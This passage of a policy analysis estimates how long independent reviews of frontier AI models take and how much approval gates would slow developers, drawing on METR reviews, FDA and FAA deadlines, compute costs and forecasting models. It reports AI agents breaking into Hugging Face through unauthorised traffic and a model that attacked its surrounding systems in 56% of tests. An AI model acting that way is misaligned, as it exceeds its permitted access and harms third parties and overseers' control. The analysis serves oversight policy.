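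METR found the evidence inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

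METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. Without that evidence, it would probably have requested much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical. So the review could end after 52 days partly because the model was already on the market.

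A board might be slower than METR, which had a head start because it had recently reviewed the sabotage assessment and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions for that review. METR also looked at only one kind of risk. But a board might be faster, because METR's work was done by a small team as part of a pilot, and 52 calendar days may contain far fewer days of full-time effort. A larger staff could also review several sections at once.

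METR's more recent *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a broader review, which would examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's latest risk assessment exercise ran from August to October 2026, so it lasted between one and three months.

### Two clocks for each generation

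By the time METR delivered its 52-day review, Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls such a backlog "review debt". A developer builds it up by training or deploying a new generation before anyone has assessed the last one's important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities well enough to decide responsibly on the next step. METR's review is only a partial example, because it was one of several checks on Opus 4.6, but it shows how easily the debt can arise when a review takes seven weeks.

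To make the debt visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two numbers for every generation. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. The team first has to write down what the review will cover, including what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. This keeps the team from changing the definition of success after seeing the results, which is also why medical researchers register trials in advance.

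That is why Rosenbacke and colleagues think checking can end even though the work of understanding may not. The team finishes when it has answered every question on its list, and it can answer the last one by naming what it could not explain. By that standard, METR could have completed its review of Sol and recorded the time horizon as unknown. Someone would then have had to decide whether to go ahead without knowing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a team can complete its review on time and still be wrong.

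They treat the speeds of checking and building as warning signs. They do not think that checking must be faster than building, or that a developer loses control when the two speeds become equal. A separate rule, which the developer publishes in advance, would hold up the next generation by listing what has to be complete before the next major step. The rule might require certain tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty.

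Developers would have reasons to manipulate both numbers. They could start the building clock late or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an independent supervisor keep the clocks, hold the raw logs and audit a sample of decisions. Until such a supervisor exists, a developer could publish its own figures and definitions without having to slow down.

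The two clocks would give a much better estimate of r than any of the testing periods above, because the reviewers would have full access and no deadline from the company. The estimate would still be imperfect, because time to check stops when the reviewers finish, while r also includes the days a board spends deciding what to do about their findings. A list of questions written in advance will also fit a predictable model better than a surprising one.

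The Hugging Face incident shows how long a surprise can take to recognise. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this two-month gap as an example of a lag that companies ought to measure, but warn against treating it as a general ratio of building to checking. The gap also doesn't measure how long a review would take, since a team looking for such behaviour might have understood it sooner.

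### Deadlines in other industries

Amodei has written that cars, aeroplanes and drugs are the best analogy for frontier AI, and that its regulator should resemble the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation and drug regulators take much longer than METR did, at least when judging a finished product.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new drug at several points, two of which are relevant here. Before a company first tests the drug on people, it submits its trial plan along with laboratory and animal results, and it may begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. Before the company can sell the drug, the FDA has to approve it based on the trial results. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within about a year of submission, or eight months for priority cases, including an initial 60-day filing period. Its goal is to meet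 these dates for 90% of applications, and in recent years it has usually met them for about that share. The statute sets a shorter limit of 180 days but lets the agency and the company agree to a longer one.

The FDA's 30-day rule is a fairly good comparison for approval at the start gate. In both cases, reviewers judge a plan using evidence from earlier work, before the expensive step begins. But under the FDA's rule the trial can start if the agency doesn't respond in time, so the rule works like a power to block rather than a requirement for approval.

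FDA approval to sell a drug is a poorer comparison. FDA reviewers read data from trials that may have taken years and use long-settled statistical methods, while AI reviewers have less data and fewer settled methods. A drug may also stay on the market for decades, so a year's review is short next to that. OpenAI took 392 days to get from GPT-5 to Astra, and a year-long review would have filled nearly all of that time.

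For commercial rocket launches, the FAA has 180 days to decide on a licence after it accepts an application. If it has not decided by day 120, it must tell the company what is delaying the decision. The 180 days exclude any consultation before acceptance, which can take months. A licence can cover several flights, but a change to the rocket or the mission may need a new review. SpaceX changed both for its Starship rocket's fifth test flight in 2024. SpaceX said the vehicle was ready in the first week of August, and the FAA authorised the flight on 12 October, about two months later. The agency had told SpaceX to expect a decision in late November.

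Launch licensing resembles once-per-generation approval in that the regulator acts before an expensive and possibly dangerous event, and a repeat of something already approved needs less review than a new design. But the FAA can estimate where debris would fall and how many people it might hit, whereas nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance that a new model will escape its developer's control.

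Research institutions have their own boards to review experiments on people and work with engineered organisms. Federal rules for these boards do not set a general deadline for a first decision. A board that meets monthly may take several weeks, and longer if it asks for changes. The process is reasonably comparable to a plan review, because the board reads a protocol before the work begins and researchers then carry on without asking about each step. But it is a poor guide to how long a plan review would take, because most of the boards' cases are much smaller than a frontier training run and the board often belongs to the same institution as the researchers.

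### A plan or a finished model

The FDA's two deadlines suggest that a plan takes much less time to review than a finished product, and the same is probably true for AI. At the start gate, reviewers would have only the developer's safety case to read and no tests to run. Security arrangements also change slowly, so reviewers who had approved a data centre's protections for one generation could focus on what had changed since.

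Reviewers could also use evidence from the previous model. METR did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although that model was already finished. METR had earlier concluded that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating outside human control, so it mainly had to confirm that the new model was a small improvement. It found no important change in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. The time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR needed only two weeks for this, surely in part because it had already done the harder work on GPT-5.

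This shortcut depends on the next model resembling the last one. If a developer plans a much larger run or a new training method, the old results are less informative about the new model, and reviewers would have to ask for more evidence in the cases where approval matters most.

The paperwork may also not accurately describe what the company does. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with the California law SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. To find out which rules the staff follow, reviewers would need to interview people and inspect records, which would add days to a plan review.

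A developer reviewing its own plans cannot always set the end date in advance. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Fourteen, 50 or 180 days

The evidence supports three values for r, all for a complete submission that reaches reviewers promptly and is not resubmitted.

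In the short case, a review takes 14 days, the time METR had to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about the middle of the range for outside testing in 2025 and 2026. This evidence is relevant because METR was testing a new model from a frontier company, but limited because METR was advising and had no decision to make. Two weeks is plausible when the tests already exist, the reviewers know the company, and the new model is a modest advance on the last. It may also be enough for a plan that differs little from an approved one, though the FDA allows itself 30 days for something similar.

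The middle case is 50 days. This rounds off the 52 days METR spent on one section of Anthropic's risk report, though the sabotage assessment took 29 days, which suggests a review could go faster. The estimate assumes that testing runs alongside the reading, since 52 days of reading followed by 14 of testing would take 66. It also assumes that reviewers can resolve their doubts by asking questions, without the developer running new experiments. Fifty days seems the most reasonable single guess for a finished model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor, but it rests on two reviews by one organisation of one company's model.

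The long case, 180 days, has the weakest evidence. It is the FAA's limit for a launch licence and the statutory limit for a new drug application, but no outside review of an AI model is known to have taken that long. METR's broader exercise in the autumn of 2026 took at most 90 days. A review might still approach 180 days if a model exceeded the range of the existing tests, as Sol did, and reviewers had to write new ones before deciding.

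## When does a review hold up the next training run?

How much of a 50-day review turns into delay depends on what else the developer still has to finish. Project planners work this out by listing the tasks, how long each one takes, and which ones have to finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks is called the critical path, and it sets the finish date. If a task on that path slips by a day, so does the whole project. Every other task has some slack, meaning it can run somewhat late without delaying the project.

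At a start gate, a run needs chips, electricity, data, a settled training recipe and an approval, and it starts once the developer has all of them. The review's slack, s, is the time from submission until everything except the approval is ready. A review of length r delays the run only by the time it takes beyond that slack, d = max(0, r − s).

Suppose a review takes 30 days and the cluster is the only other unfinished item. If the cluster is ready 60 days after submission, the approval arrives 30 days before it is needed, and d is 0. If the cluster is ready after 10 days, it waits 20 days for the approval. If it is ready on the day of submission, the run waits the full 30 days. The table also covers reviews of 14, 50 and 180 days.

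| Cluster ready | 14-day review | 30-day review | 50-day review | 180-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 60 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| In 10 days | 4 | 20 | 40 | 170 |
| Already | 14 | 30 | 50 | 180 |

A review delays the next training run only if it takes longer than the slowest other remaining task. If the cluster is 10 days away but the training data needs another 25, a 30-day review adds only 5 days.

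A developer can also create slack by submitting earlier, and each day earlier shortens the delay by a day until the delay reaches zero. To do this, it has to know roughly when everything else will be ready and have the evidence in hand when it submits.

### What finishes last

Construction is usually the last thing to finish at a new site, and it sometimes runs months late. If a developer submitted its plan a month or two before the planned opening and the site opened late, even a slow reviewer would probably answer before the chips could run.

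Chips can also arrive with much less warning. Anthropic had planned for 10-fold annual growth, but in early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). To meet the demand, it rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's Memphis site, and expected more than 220,000 chips within the month. A developer that rented chips for a training run on those terms would have at most about 30 days to finish a review before the chips arrived. A 14-day review could fit in that time, but a 50-day review would delay the run by at least about 20 days.

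Chips were scarce across the industry that spring. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called allocating them "pain and suffering", and Fortune (2026) reported that even Nvidia's own researchers were short of them. A training run may therefore have to wait for another job to finish, and a review can also take place during that wait.

Since one cluster trains several generations, most runs wait for the previous run to end, or for researchers to decide what to train, rather than for a new cluster to be built. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the computing budget goes on deciding what to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went on the final runs that produced its released models. The figures for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6%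 and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

Research can take a large share of spending without setting the start date, because an expensive task can finish early. But much of this work has to come before the run, since its purpose is to settle the recipe. That limits how far a review can overlap with it, because reviewers cannot finish judging a plan that the developer is still changing, unless the regulator accepts a submission that leaves some choices open.

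Research also makes slack hard to measure, because experiments have no natural end. A developer that keeps experimenting during a review might have started the run on the first day if allowed, in which case the slack was zero, or it might have wanted those extra weeks anyway. Only the developer knows which, and if it dislikes the rule, it has a reason to say it was ready to start.

There is less evidence about data. Developers generate synthetic data before a run, as Denain and Wu note, but none has published a case in which unfinished data held up a large run.

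No developer has published how long its clusters wait between runs, so we don't know how often each row of the table applies. For the first run on a new site, no delay seems most likely. For later runs on the same site, the chips are already there and the developer may have settled the recipe while the previous model was training, so those runs are closer to the bottom row unless the developer submits for review early.

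In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models. It gave missing safety evidence as the reason and did not mention chips or power. OpenAI chose the hold itself, so the case doesn't show how long a regulator would take.

### Early evidence and late evidence

When a developer needs approval to start a training run, it can prepare much of its safety case, such as the security arrangements and the testing plan, well before the run. Reviewers can inspect the security and monitoring systems while the data center is still under construction.

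Doing this work late can delay research, as it did at OpenAI over the summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had to build stronger isolation for code that its models write, cut risky workloads off from the internet, and extend its monitoring, all while its models were in training. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new systems. Little of that work required a particular model to test, so OpenAI might have lost few days or none if it had finished the work before the summer.

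Results from smaller training runs fall in between. OpenAI used such runs during the August hold to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A developer could do the same months ahead on spare chips, though a small run may not show how a much larger one will turn out.

Other evidence can come only from testing the previous model once it is finished or nearly so. OpenAI needed 25 days, until 1 September, to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had met those flaws in its training data, so it had to build a new test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

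Some late evidence comes from tests that nobody thought to run earlier. The Hugging Face break-in prompted OpenAI to test whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A reviewer deciding on Astra's successor would want these results, but OpenAI could not have planned the test before the summer.

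If approval depends on evidence that arrives after pretraining, the delay can be longer than the review. Suppose pretraining ends and frees the cluster, post-training and testing the new model take another 50 days, and the review then takes 30. The next run could have started as soon as the cluster was free, but under the rule it starts 80 days later. The formula gives a delay of only 30 days because it counts from a complete submission, which leaves out the 50 days of post-training and testing.

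A regulator could avoid most of this delay by accepting the plan early and checking only the late test results in a second, shorter review. It could also accept results from an unfinished version of the previous model. Either would save weeks, but reviewers would learn less about the model most similar to the one under review.

### The cost of a cluster that is ready and waiting

When the cluster is ready and the approval is not, the developer loses money as well as time. A simple estimate of the idle cost per day is

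capital cost ÷ service life in days × share of chips with no other work

Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion, and the buildings, power equipment and land another $14 billion. The hardware alone costs about $20 million a day if it lasts four years. If the developer can move 80% of the chips to other work, leaving the other 20% idle for a 30-day wait costs about $120 million.

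A fuller estimate should include the building, staff, electricity and financing. Epoch AI includes these and estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site owned by a large American cloud company costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), an independent estimate, gives $9 billion to $11 billion a year, assuming the hardware lasts five years and the building 10 to 15.

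| Basis for one gigawatt | Per year | Per day | 30 days, no reuse | 30 days, 80% reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone, four-year life | $7.5 billion | $21 million | $620 million | $120 million |
| Epoch AI, seven-year hardware life | $7 billion | $19 million | $580 million | $120 million |
| Epoch AI, main estimate | $8.5 billion | $23 million | $700 million | $140 million |
| *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* | $9–11 billion | $25–30 million | $740–900 million | $150–180 million |
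| Epoch AI, three-year hardware life | $13 billion | $36 million | $1,070 million | $210 million |

The last four rows are slightly too high for an idle cluster because idle chips use less electricity. The share of chips reused matters far more than the choice of cost estimate. The main estimate is five times higher with no reuse than with 80% reuse.

The 80% is an assumption, because no company has published how much of a waiting cluster it can put to other work. Evidence suggests the share could be high in 2026. Final runs take a small share of a developer's research computing over a year, and serving customers also takes a great deal of computing. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic schedules training around peak customer hours, according to an unnamed source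 in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so at least some chips can switch between the two jobs.

A developer could also rent out its spare chips, which are worth a lot. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), says Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for capacity at the two Colossus sites, while SpaceX trains its own model, Grok 5, at one of them. But the deal runs until May 2029, and either side must give 90 days' notice to end it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also reports. A lease like that can't fill a 30-day gap, so the developer would need a short-term tenant or its own use for the chips.

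Using the chips for other work does not remove the whole loss. The developer had chosen to use them for the big run, so the other work is presumably worth less to it. Denain and Wu point out that experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

Smaller clusters cost less to leave idle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Renting the whole cluster would therefore cost between $1.4 million and $7.2 million a day. If 80% of the chips were reused during a 30-day wait, the idle ones would cost roughly $9 million to $43 million. For a cluster of any size, the same wait would waste about 1.6% of a year's spending on it.

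OpenAI has not said what its summer pauses cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million, but this excludes the value of the runs that OpenAI postponed. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, so many of the chips probably stayed in use.

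### What the developer gains by waiting

Algorithms improve while the developer waits, so the postponed run needs less computation to reach the same result. This idea comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI analysis of how long a run can sensibly last.

They imagine a developer with a fixed budget that has to finish a run by a deadline, T, and must choose when to start, S. A later start buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a steady rate g, so that at time t it is H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt). A run that starts at S and ends at T then gets this much computation per dollar:

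H(S) × (T − S)

If a run must end at time T, delaying its start S raises the computation done per unit of time at the proportional rate g and shortens the run at the proportional rate 1/(T − S). The two effects balance when T − S = 1/g, so a run of that length does the most computation. A developer that plans a longer run would get more computation by starting later.

Better algorithms have a similar effect to better chips, so their growth rate adds to g. Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 3.6 years from hardware progress alone and 1.2 years with algorithmic progress included. If budgets also grow and the developer has to buy all its chips before the run, the limit falls to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case where the developer can install new chips during the run, and the limit is 10.2 months.

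Epoch AI later updated the growth rates to about 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times a year for the computing power that a dollar buys. The continuous rates, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30, add up to 1.40. The limit on useful run length is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch's nine-month ceiling comes from this estimate. It leaves out growing budgets because developers can now add chips partway through a run.

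When a cluster is ready and waiting, the developer has already bought its chips, so only algorithmic progress can offset any of the delay. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows by a factor of 3^(30/365), or about 1.09, in 30 days. A run that starts 30 days late therefore needs about 9% less computation to produce an equally good model. A run that would have taken 90 days takes about 82 and finishes 22 days late, which recovers about a quarter of the delay. The developer could instead run for the full 90 days and get a somewhat better model 30 days late.

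The share of the delay that the developer recovers depends mostly on the length of the run. For short waits, that share is roughly the run length divided by 332 days (1/1.10 of a year), so a run of five and a half months would recover nearly half of a 30-day delay. The share also depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which Epoch estimates at 2 to 6 times a year. With a 90-day run, the developer recovers about 5 of the 30 days at the low end of that range and about 12 at the high end.

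All of this assumes that progress is smooth and that the developer can use it immediately. Over a single month, progress could easily be zero, or one good idea could be worth far more than 9%. The developer also needs to add the improvements to the recipe during the review, and a reviewer may treat a changed recipe as a new submission. A developer that freezes its plan to get a quick answer gives up most of the gain.

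There is good evidence that developers do not plan their training runs the way Epoch's analysis assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentoring programme between Epoch and a Harvard student group, compared the theory with data on 95 training runs. On average, developers used chips that were two and a half years old and gave about half the computing power per dollar of the best available. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar, even among the largest runs, so developers could have gained by training for longer but chose not to. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they and others rarely think about delaying a run to get better hardware.

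The post states more than 95% confidence that the theory misdescribes past decisions, and 85% that it will misdescribe future ones. But it describes most of the theory's upper limits as plausible. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest limit, estimated at the time to be 5.4 months. The data are also from 2023 and earlier, before developers were building gigawatt clusters.

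Algorithms improve while a developer has to wait, whether or not companies choose run lengths this way. But the EleutherAI group also observes that developers sometimes adopt a new training method partway through a run. A developer that started on time could then have used some of the same improvements, which reduces the late starter's advantage. So a quarter is closer to the most that a 90-day run would recover at Epoch's central rate of progress than to a typical figure.

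## Does the delay stay fixed, or add up over generations?

If a developer needed approval only once, a delay of d days would make that model and every later one d days late. If it needs approval for every generation, the delays add up, and it is n × d days behind after n generations. With a 30-day delay, it is 30 days behind after one generation and 300 days behind after ten.

So a delay that is the same for each generation does not add up to a fixed lag. It lowers the rate of progress. Each generation takes T + d days where it used to take T, and generations arrive at

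T / (T + d)

of their former speed. Take a delay of 30 days. A developer with a generation interval of 390 days, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, becomes about 7% slower. If the interval is 65 days, the average gap when every OpenAI release in that period counts, the same delay makes the developer about 32% slower. The table gives the slowdown for other intervals and delays.

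| Interval without review (T) | d = 14 days | d = 30 days | d = 50 days | d = 90 days | d = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 days | 3% | 7% | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| 259 days | 5% | 10% | 16% | 26% | 41% |
| 133 days | 10% | 18% | 27% | 40% | 58% |
| 90 days | 13% | 25% | 36% | 50% | 67% |
| 65 days | 18% | 32% | 43% | 58% | 73% |
| 30 days | 32% | 50% | 63% | 75% | 86% |

After three years of 30-day delays, the developer with the 390-day interval is about 80 days behind, while the one with the 65-day interval is almost a year behind because it has gone through review four times as often.

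The claim that approval causes only a small, fixed lag therefore depends on the interval between generations, T, staying long. To keep the slowdown under 10%, the delay per generation, d, has to be less than a ninth of T. If T is 390 days, d can be up to 43 days, which is close to the middle estimate for a review. If T is 65 days, d can be only 7 days, half the time METR had for its quick check of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

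### Are the intervals getting shorter?

If only whole-number versions count, OpenAI's latest gap between models was less than half as long as the one before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later on 9 November. The later models may be updates rather than a new generation, though, and two dates are too few to show a trend.

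METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because it measures ability, which doesn't depend on what a company calls a new version. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a generation means a fixed gain in ability, doubling the rate halves T. A developer's 390-day interval would shrink to 195 days, and a 30-day delay would slow the developer by 13% instead of 7%. At three times the old rate, the interval would be 130 days and the slowdown 19%.

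The case for a steady acceleration rests partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with an unchanged rate before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule this out. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic blacked out the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this.

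Several things, including limited compute, could keep T from shrinking much further. A developer with enough chips for only one large pretraining run at a time can't start the next until the last one ends. Its T is therefore at least the 90 days or so that such a run takes, and a 30-day delay slows it by up to 25%. It could split the cluster and train two models at once, but each would be smaller or take longer.

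Hardware sets a higher minimum time between generations if each one needs a much larger cluster. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 more Nvidia A100 chips for its research cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. New data centres take even longer. If a generation is defined by a tenfold increase in computation, new ones could hardly arrive more than once a year, however good AI became at research. This minimum doesn't apply to generations that come from further post-training, because they need no new construction.

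A shortage of training data might also slow AI progress. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists expect AI to generate its own training material, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. Sceptics doubt that this will carry over quickly to work where answers are harder to check. If they are right, AI research, which is mostly software work, may speed up for a while before the lack of data elsewhere matters.

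Slow steps such as construction keep T long, and they also tend to create slack because a review can overlap with them. Without slow steps between generations, T is short and the review has less to overlap with, so d is probably larger. The rule slows a developer least when its progress depends on construction and most when it depends on research.

### When lost time comes back

The formula T / (T + d) assumes that each generation starts when the last one finishes, which isn't always true. Suppose the next generation needs a new data centre that opens on 1 March. If the previous model finishes 30 days late but still by the end of February, the next run starts on 1 March anyway, so the delay doesn't carry over.

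The formula also counts generations, but a delayed generation may be a better one. Suppose algorithms and chips improve at a steady pace that doesn't depend on the developer's newest model. A developer with a 65-day interval and a 30-day delay releases a model every 95 days. Its tenth model is 300 days late but benefits from 300 more days of research. At Epoch AI's central estimate, the algorithmic progress alone over those days is equivalent to about 2.5 times as much computation. The developer releases fewer models, but each improves more on the last. At any given time, its newest model is on average 15 days older than it would otherwise have been, or 45 days older if the developer has to freeze its training recipe during the review. Neither number grows with the number of generations.

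Approval adds a fixed delay unless the newest model does much of the research for the next one. In that case, a late model also delays the research, so the delays add up over generations.

In late 2026, the delay seems to fall somewhere between fixed and cumulative. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Eli Lifland, a forecaster quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, another post by thezvi. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, AI provides about 40% of current progress. The other 60% would come from people and more computing power, and would continue during a review. An approval gate can cumulatively slow only the AI share, which is growing.

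### The AI Futures Project's estimates

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which came out the day after Amodei's second essay, estimates how long the essay's main proposals would delay two milestones. One is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and so automates it fully. The other is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the pace of AI development.

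- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months. It would delay automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.
- Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the same milestones by about 2 weeks and about 4 weeks.
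- Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Lifland wants AI development to slow down, so he counts each of these delays as a benefit. He calls the 60-to-90-day wait a good first step and would make it longer. He thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile, partly as practice.

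The estimates come from a model that his group published in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and has since adjusted. It forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It builds on older forecasts that measured AI progress in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used this measure to estimate when developers could afford as much computation as it would take to train a human brain. Her median estimate was 2050.

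According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, later models added a feedback loop. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE split AI research into many tasks and forecast when AI could do each one. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI, which takes over still more tasks. A waiting period slows this loop by temporarily keeping the newest model out of it.

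### Why the estimates differ from the simple formula

Suppose that without any rule the milestones would arrive a year after January 2027, and that the developer loses every day of each 14-day wait. With 65 days between generations, it would go through 5.6 generations in that year and lose 79 days. With 390 days between them, it would go through less than one generation and lose about 13 days. Lifland's medians mostly fall between the two.

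| Waiting period | n × d with T = 390 days | n × d with T = 65 days | Lifland: AI research | Lifland: white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13 days | 79 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 56 to 84 days | 337 to 505 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Häggström estimates that the 14-day wait would gain less than three months over six generations. This is the same kind of sum (6 × 14 = 84 days), with each day of the wait counted as a day lost.

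But the developer doesn't lose the whole day. Suppose the new model would make research k times as fast. During a wait of W days, the developer does W days of work at its old speed. With the new model, it could have done that work in W/k days. If the next generation takes longer than the wait, the added delay is

d = W × (1 − 1/k)

A 60-day wait for a new model sets research back about 5 days if the model makes research 10% faster, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. In the same two cases, a 14-day wait sets research back about 1 day and 7 days. The same calculation applies to an approval at the research gate, with the length of the review in place of W.

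These losses still add up. If models improve in many small steps and the developer waits before using each new model, the total delay is roughly W × ln K, where W is the length of each wait and K is how many times faster research has become since the rule began. With a 14-day wait, the total delay would be about 14 days once research is 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and about 28 days once it is 7.4 times as fast.

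Those match Lifland's two medians for the 14-day wait. For waits of 60 to 90 days, the same speedups give delays of 60 to 90 days and 120 to 180 days. These are slightly above his figures, as expected, because the approximation overestimates delays for long waits. His model includes far more than this approximation, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the approximation may help explain why his delays are about one waiting period for the first milestone and two for the second, rather than the five or six that counting generations would give.

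The approximation can also be applied to the past. If AI raised Anthropic's pace of progress from 1 to 1.8, as METR's guess implies, a 14-day wait in force all along would have delayed the company by about 8 days in total, and a 60-day wait by about 35. The rule causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, but the delay grows as AI speeds research up.

### Why a late training run costs so little

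A six-week delay to pretraining would set development back 42 days if nothing made up for it. Lifland estimates about a sixteenth of that. He considers the delay minor because Anthropic's research and development continued during it. The delay also happens only once, whereas the waiting period applies to every new model.

When a training run starts late, researchers still have their best existing model. They can use the chips meant for the run for experiments and build what they learn into the run when it starts. A delay after training, however, withholds a finished model just when it would be most useful.

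The figure of 2 to 3 days is less reliable the more the next model's ability depends on a new pretraining run. If post-training still produces most of the progress, as thezvi found for OpenAI up to late 2025, a late run matters little. If Pachocki is right about the importance of pretraining, the delay probably has a larger effect. A model in which ability rises smoothly may also understate the effect of postponing one large jump. Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial delay.

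The estimate implies that a day of delay at the start gate sets a developer back much less than a day at the research gate, at least when the developer can carry on with everything else. If a regulator held up every pretraining run by six weeks and each delay set the developer back 3 days, the total over five generations would be 15 days. This extrapolates from one delay, and it would fail if the developer ran out of useful experiments or if its older base model stopped improving with further post-training.

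### How much weight the estimates can bear

Lifland describes his assumptions as generous to the waiting period: it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could use small improvements immediately, and perhaps divide a large improvement into small ones, which would shorten the delay. Requiring approval only for new generations would leave the same gap.

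He also warns that his medians come from wide distributions, and his group's forecasts have moved a lot. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its previous model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. Three months later, the group had moved its forecasts earlier again. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from around 2030 to 2027. The group now puts the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

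In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He adds that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates a lot.

The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates. In the simple approximation, the delay depends on how much AI speeds up research, not on whether that happens in 2027 or 2030. The estimates would be too high if the speedup turned out smaller, for example because a shortage of data or computing power held the loop back. If AI sped up research only by half in total, a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about 24 days.

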